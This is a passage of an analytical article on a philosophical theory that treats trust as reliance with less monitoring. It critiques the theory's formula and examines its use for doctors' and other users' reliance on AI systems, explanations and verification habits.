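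Loi and colleagues say that the formula can be proved to satisfy M2, but they do not give the proof. The claim is true for any positive amount of monitoring if one reliability curve is higher than the other at every point from zero to the planned level. The stakes are then higher at every point, the integral is smaller and trust is greater.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò partly answer this in footnote 15, where they note that perceived reliability cannot change at just one level of monitoring, because the curves are continuous and always rising until they reach certainty. If Claire becomes more confident at $65,000, she must also become more confident at nearby levels, but not necessarily at $5,000. The other team's curve meets every condition in the paper, since it is continuous, rises steadily and starts above 40%, yet it still crosses the original team's curve at about $58,000.

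In this example the formula seems more sensible than the axiom. The other team's slight advantage at $65,000 depends on heavy supervision, and Claire can reasonably have less trust in people who would probably fail if she left them alone.

There is also a more general reason to restrict M2 to curves that do not cross. Suppose the doubtful CEO planned $1,000 of monitoring and a nearly certain CEO planned $1,001. The paper's conditions allow a curve steep enough that a third, imaginary CEO is less confident than the doubtful CEO at $1,000 but more confident than the nearly certain CEO at $1,001. By M2, the doubtful CEO trusts more than the imaginary CEO at $1,000. By M1, the imaginary CEO trusts more at $1,000 than at $1,001, and by M2 again, she trusts more at $1,001 than the nearly certain CEO. The doubtful CEO therefore trusts more than the nearly certain one.

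So the doubtful CEO trusts her team more than the nearly certain CEO trusts his, because of one dollar. The same argument works for any two people with different monitoring plans in the same context, including the publisher's plans for Ana and Ben. If M2 applied to crossing curves, the person who monitored less would always trust more, and reliability would matter only when both monitored equally.

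## Using the theory for reliance on AI, 2022 to 2026

Ferrario and Loi applied the graded idea of trust to AI in 2022, a year before the formula appeared in *Synthese*. They asked what it could mean to say, as researchers often do, that explainability "fosters" trust in AI. Explainability covers methods that show users how an AI system works or why it produced a particular output. Ferrario and Loi's main example was doctors who work with diagnostic systems.

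### Explanations and the physician's trust

They argue that explainability fosters trust if and only if it justifies the user's belief that the system is trustworthy, and this belief leads the user to monitor the system less. The system's actual trustworthiness must also cause the belief. A doctor who checks the system less because its interface looks professional does not meet this condition, even if the system is trustworthy.

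The requirement that the belief cause the drop in monitoring also deals with a problem in the 2023 theory. In a footnote, Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who has good reason to think an AI system works and wishes he could supervise it, but is not free to. They deny that he has warranted paradigmatic trust, because his belief is not the reason he doesn't supervise the system. Under the 2023 formula, he would have full trust, like the person who is threatened into not checking.

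Their four types of physician come from combining two levels of monitoring with the presence or absence of a well-founded belief:

| | Little monitoring | A lot of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded belief that the AI is trustworthy | Trained physician: high paradigmatic trust | Careful physician: reflective trust only |
| No well-founded belief | Naive enthusiast: high trust without good grounds | Sceptical physician: very low trust or none |

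The trained physician has used the system many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its internal logic with the engineers. The enthusiast relies on superficial praise from colleagues or on how easy the system is to use. The sceptic started the job a few days ago and has never used the system, so very low trust is the right response.

The careful physician fits the table less well. He thinks the system works as promised, but only if a skilled doctor supervises it to catch obvious errors. In the 2020 model, a trustworthy system is one that people have reason to rely on *without* control. By that definition, he does not believe the system is trustworthy, so he belongs in the same box as the sceptic, though he has a higher opinion of the system.

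Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can meet their condition. An explanation does not make the algorithm more accurate. Developers can use explanations to find and fix faults, but afterwards the improved system's reliability is what justifies trusting it. A physician can use an explanation to decide whether a suspicious output is an error, but this is a form of monitoring, so it cannot count as an increase in her trust. Some physicians may still check less because they have seen explanations, but Ferrario and Loi think this trust would not be justified.

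One objection is that checking can build trust if the checks keep going well. Ferrario and Loi reply that explanations can raise trust in future interactions only if they have already helped developers make the system more reliable. This condition seems too strict. The trained physician in their own example is justified in checking less because he has learned where the system goes wrong, and explanations could teach another physician the same thing even if the system stayed the same.

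*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* extends the argument to how users treat a system's explanations once they trust the system. Explanations are useful only to people who examine them critically, but trusting a system means not thinking about whether it is reliable, so a doctor who trusts the system may stop scrutinising its explanations. One solution the paper suggests is to have different people trust the system and scrutinise its explanations.

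### The patient's trust in physician and AI together

Ferrario and Loi had already described such an arrangement. A patient usually relies on a physician who uses an AI system, and they call the physician and the AI an "AI-user dyad". Explanations can make the pair more reliable without changing the AI, because the physician may catch more of its errors.

In their example, an experienced dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. He is tempted to ignore the system but hesitates, because on average it is more accurate than doctors with his experience. He uses an explanation method that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. These are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. Because he monitored the AI heavily, he trusted it less in this case, but his patient now has more reason to trust the diagnosis.

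For the public to trust AI, it must be able to trust at least some users not to trust AI fully, which Ferrario and Loi call an apparent paradox. The paradox is only apparent because the patient and the dermatologist trust different things.

Ferrario and Loi think that patients judging an AI system on its own should care about test results instead of explanations. In their view, an opaque system that has succeeded on many varied cases deserves more trust than an explainable one that developers have tested on only a few. But when a particular doctor uses a particular system, large amounts of test data on the two together are hard to produce, and hospitals are unlikely to show them to patients. The availability of explanations can then serve as indirect evidence that the doctor and the system together are reliable.

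The strength of this evidence depends on whether explanations help doctors catch errors. In the dermatologist's case, the explanation reveals an obvious fault. If it had highlighted the lesion itself, he still would not have known whether he or the system was right. Ferrario and Loi recognise that this question needs experiments, and they cite the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who doubts that physicians are good at detecting AI errors.

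### Appropriate, efficient and calibrated reliance

Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared online in December 2025, turns the theory into a general account of what people should expect when they rely on AI. He thinks reliance should be appropriate, efficient and calibrated:

- **Appropriate:** users follow the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong.
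- **Efficient:** they do not waste time, effort or other resources.
- **Calibrated:** they rely on the system because of its actual capabilities, which they have assessed correctly.

In this account, trust measures how efficiently a person relies on something. Ferrario's example is a pulmonologist who uses an AI system to decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. He and his colleagues are all good at telling when to follow the system. But he also keeps consulting its documentation, compares it with the latest research, interrupts other doctors on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and has had a data engineer build him an interface for inspecting the system. He achieves the same results as his colleagues with far more effort, so his reliance is less efficient and he trusts the system less.

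His hospital also requires a series of checks that he cannot skip. Ferrario argues that his trust can still grow under these rules, because he can become more confident in the system as he learns more about it.

Calibration concerns a person's reasons for relying on a system. Ferrario defines a trustworthy AI system as one with a capability that gives people reasons to rely on it with high trust. The pulmonologist would not have followed the system on one difficult image without the accuracy information in his special interface. Looking up that information took effort, which lowered his trust on that occasion, but what he learned may justify fewer checks later. Ferrario also proposes testing whether an explanation module has this effect over repeated use. This allows more scope for explanations to build a user's trust than the 2022 paper did.

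Equating trust with efficiency works for the pulmonologist because his extra checks do not improve his results, but it works less well when checking does improve results.

### A reviewer of AI drafts

Suppose a reviewer decides whether her company can use drafts written by an AI system. A good draft is worth $200, a bad one costs the company $300, and she plans to spend $50 worth of her time checking each draft. (The example and its figures are not in any of the papers. The calculation uses the 2023 formula with the linear family and q = 2.)

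| Confidence without checking | Stakes without checking | Stakes with $50 of checking | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $150 | $200 | 0.78 |
| 70% | $50 | $100 | 0.59 |
| 50% | −$50 | $0 | No value |

At 70%, for example, the integral is ln(100/50), or about 0.69, and trust is 1/1.69 = 0.59.

Now suppose the company requires the $50 check. If the reviewer's confidence in unchecked drafts rises from 70% to 90%, her trust rises from 0.59 to 0.78, as Ferrario would expect. But it can never exceed 0.80, which it reaches if she is certain that every draft is good. This is the reverse of the threat case, because the formula counts the check against her trust even if she thinks it is pointless and does it only because of the rule.

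Checking may also work better than the linear family assumes. Suppose $50 of checking raised her confidence in a straight line from 70% to 95%. She could then expect a profit of $125 per draft after paying for the check, compared with $50 without checking. Checking would be the better use of resources, even though it would lower her trust from 1 to 0.67. Trust can therefore indicate efficiency only when people get equally good results, as the pulmonologist and his colleagues do.

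At 50% confidence, using unchecked drafts would lose the company $50 on average. With the linear family's weak checks, the stakes only reach zero, so the company loses what it spends on checking. But if spending $50 on checking raised her confidence to 95%, the expected profit would again be $125. It would then make sense to use an unreliable system and check everything it produces.

The formula still gives no value here, because it adds up the effects of monitoring starting from zero monitoring, where the reviewer's stakes are negative. Under the 2023 definition, though, she can have some degree of trust, since her stakes are positive at the level of checking she plans. In a footnote, Loi and colleagues allow for cases where the stakes become positive only above some level of monitoring. Starting the sum where the stakes reach zero does not fix the formula, because if confidence rises in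 a straight line, the integral is infinite and trust is zero.

Zero may be a reasonable score for someone who relies on her own checks. But the formula would give her the same score whether her confidence in unchecked drafts was 59%, which is almost high enough to use them without checking, or only 5%.

### Does the AI share the user's goal?

The 2023 theory may not apply to the reviewer at all. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò say that it covers reliance on artificial agents, but they also require the trustor and trustee to share a goal, and an image classifier probably has no goals. A system that plans and carries out tasks is a better candidate, though philosophers disagree about whether it has goals or only behaves as if it did.

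In 2025, Ferrario avoided the problem by adopting the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of reliance. Under this definition, to rely on something to do a certain thing is to act on the supposition that it will. The definition does not require a shared goal and covers people, machines and natural processes, so a sailor can rely on the tide to peak at 8:30.

A drawback of the definition is that it again counts Kant's neighbours as relying on him, since they acted on the supposition that he would take his walk on time. Ferrario also holds that wherever there is reliance there is trust, so on his view the neighbours trusted Kant and a sailor trusts the tide.

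That last claim also conflicts with the formula. Goldberg's kind of reliance requires no belief about whether the thing relied on will happen, but the stakes depend on the probability that the trustor assigns to success. Someone who relies without that belief has no stakes, and so no level of trust. Someone who has to rely on a system that she expects to do more harm than good also has no level of trust.

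A smaller change to the 2023 condition might have been enough, such as requiring that Y either share the goal or have the function of achieving it. A diagnostic system has the function of classifying X-rays correctly because its designers built it for that purpose. Kant's walks did not have the function of setting clocks, and tides have no designer, so neither would count.

### Ryan's objection

The broader the definition, the more important it is to ask whether it still describes trust. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the people and organisations behind it.

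Ryan considers rational, affective and normative accounts of trust. Rational accounts define trusting someone as predicting that they will do what one wants. Affective accounts, such as Baier's, also require good will from the trustee, and normative accounts add a commitment that the trustee can be blamed for breaking. AI can satisfy only the rational accounts, and Ryan thinks these describe reliance rather than trust.

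One of Ryan's examples, taken from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but if they know his motive, he can disappoint but not betray them. Ryan thinks the same is true of AI. In another example, a self-driving car will not run a red light on the way to the hospital. The passenger may feel let down, but the car has not betrayed him, because its programming left it no choice.

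Ferrario replies that this kind of argument assumes that an account of trust between people must also fit AI. Philosophers have not agreed on an account even for people, and the main candidates face counterexamples. For example, a child trusts a parent without rationally assessing them, and professionals can trust each other's competence with little thought of good will. Anyone who applies one of these accounts to machines therefore has to justify that choice. Ferrario justifies his own account by its practical use in describing how efficiently people rely on AI, and does not expect it to persuade everyone.

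This is a good reply to the claim that trust in AI is impossible by definition, but it does not show that the formula measures anything more than a way of relying. If the employer's staff expect fair treatment and plan no checks, they trust him fully according to the formula. Ryan would consider that a mistake, whereas Loi, Ferrario and Viganò allow a trustee's self-interest to be a reason for confidence. They therefore disagree partly about which relationships should be called "trust".

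Ryan also has a practical worry that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision system, he wants the manufacturer to answer for it. The monitoring account allows this, because how closely a driver watches the car does not settle who is to blame for a crash. The word "trustworthy" might still encourage people to blame the machine, but neither Ryan nor Ferrario tests whether it does.

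### Reception

*When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an October 2026 article about doctors and AI, accepts that an algorithm has no commitments and cannot answer for anything. It still finds a use for the idea of trust as reliance with less monitoring, which it calls "a thinner species of reliance".

The idea of trust as anti-monitoring has also reached software engineering, in a somewhat distorted form. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research on coding assistants, reports that philosophy treats anti-monitoring as essential to trust, and explains it as being unable to monitor the trustee. Many philosophers do not consider it essential, and Loi and colleagues' analysis concerns how much people plan to monitor, not how much they could.

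There seems to be little published criticism of the 2023 formula itself. Ferrario's paper is the most detailed later discussion, but he does not re-examine the mathematics. He acknowledges that the theory needs a better account of how people form the probabilities behind the stakes, and that nobody has yet systematically validated the framework with data.

### How much people check

Some recent studies measure parts of what such a validation would need. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of the 63 people (35%) who briefly tried an AI system for systematic literature reviews said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. The paper suggests that fluent, confident and well-structured output can make people feel less need to check, which is how Ferrario and Loi's naive enthusiast comes to trust a system.

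If those 22 people meant what they said and expected to gain from using the system, the formula would give them all full trust. It could not score the other 41, because the published results do not include how much they would check or what a correct or faulty summary would be worth to them. The study measured trust as willingness to accept unchecked output. This suggests that the definition fits how some researchers already use the word, but it also means the study cannot independently test whether people who check less trust more.

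Non-researchers were somewhat more willing than researchers to accept unchecked output (43.5% against 30%), a difference that the paper treats only as a hypothesis for a larger study. Under the theory, non-researchers may be more confident in the system. They may also have less to lose from a mistake, or need more effort to check the output because they lack the expertise, but neither of these would mean that they think better of the system.

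*Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey about the hidden work of using AI, comes closer to measuring the amount of monitoring. Respondents reported whether they verify AI outputs and how many sources they consult when they do. But a ten-second search and an hour with a local expert each count as one source, while the formula depends on the resources each check uses. Both studies also rely on people's own reports of their checking. Records of the time people spend checking would be better evidence, if researchers also asked them beforehand how much checking they planned.
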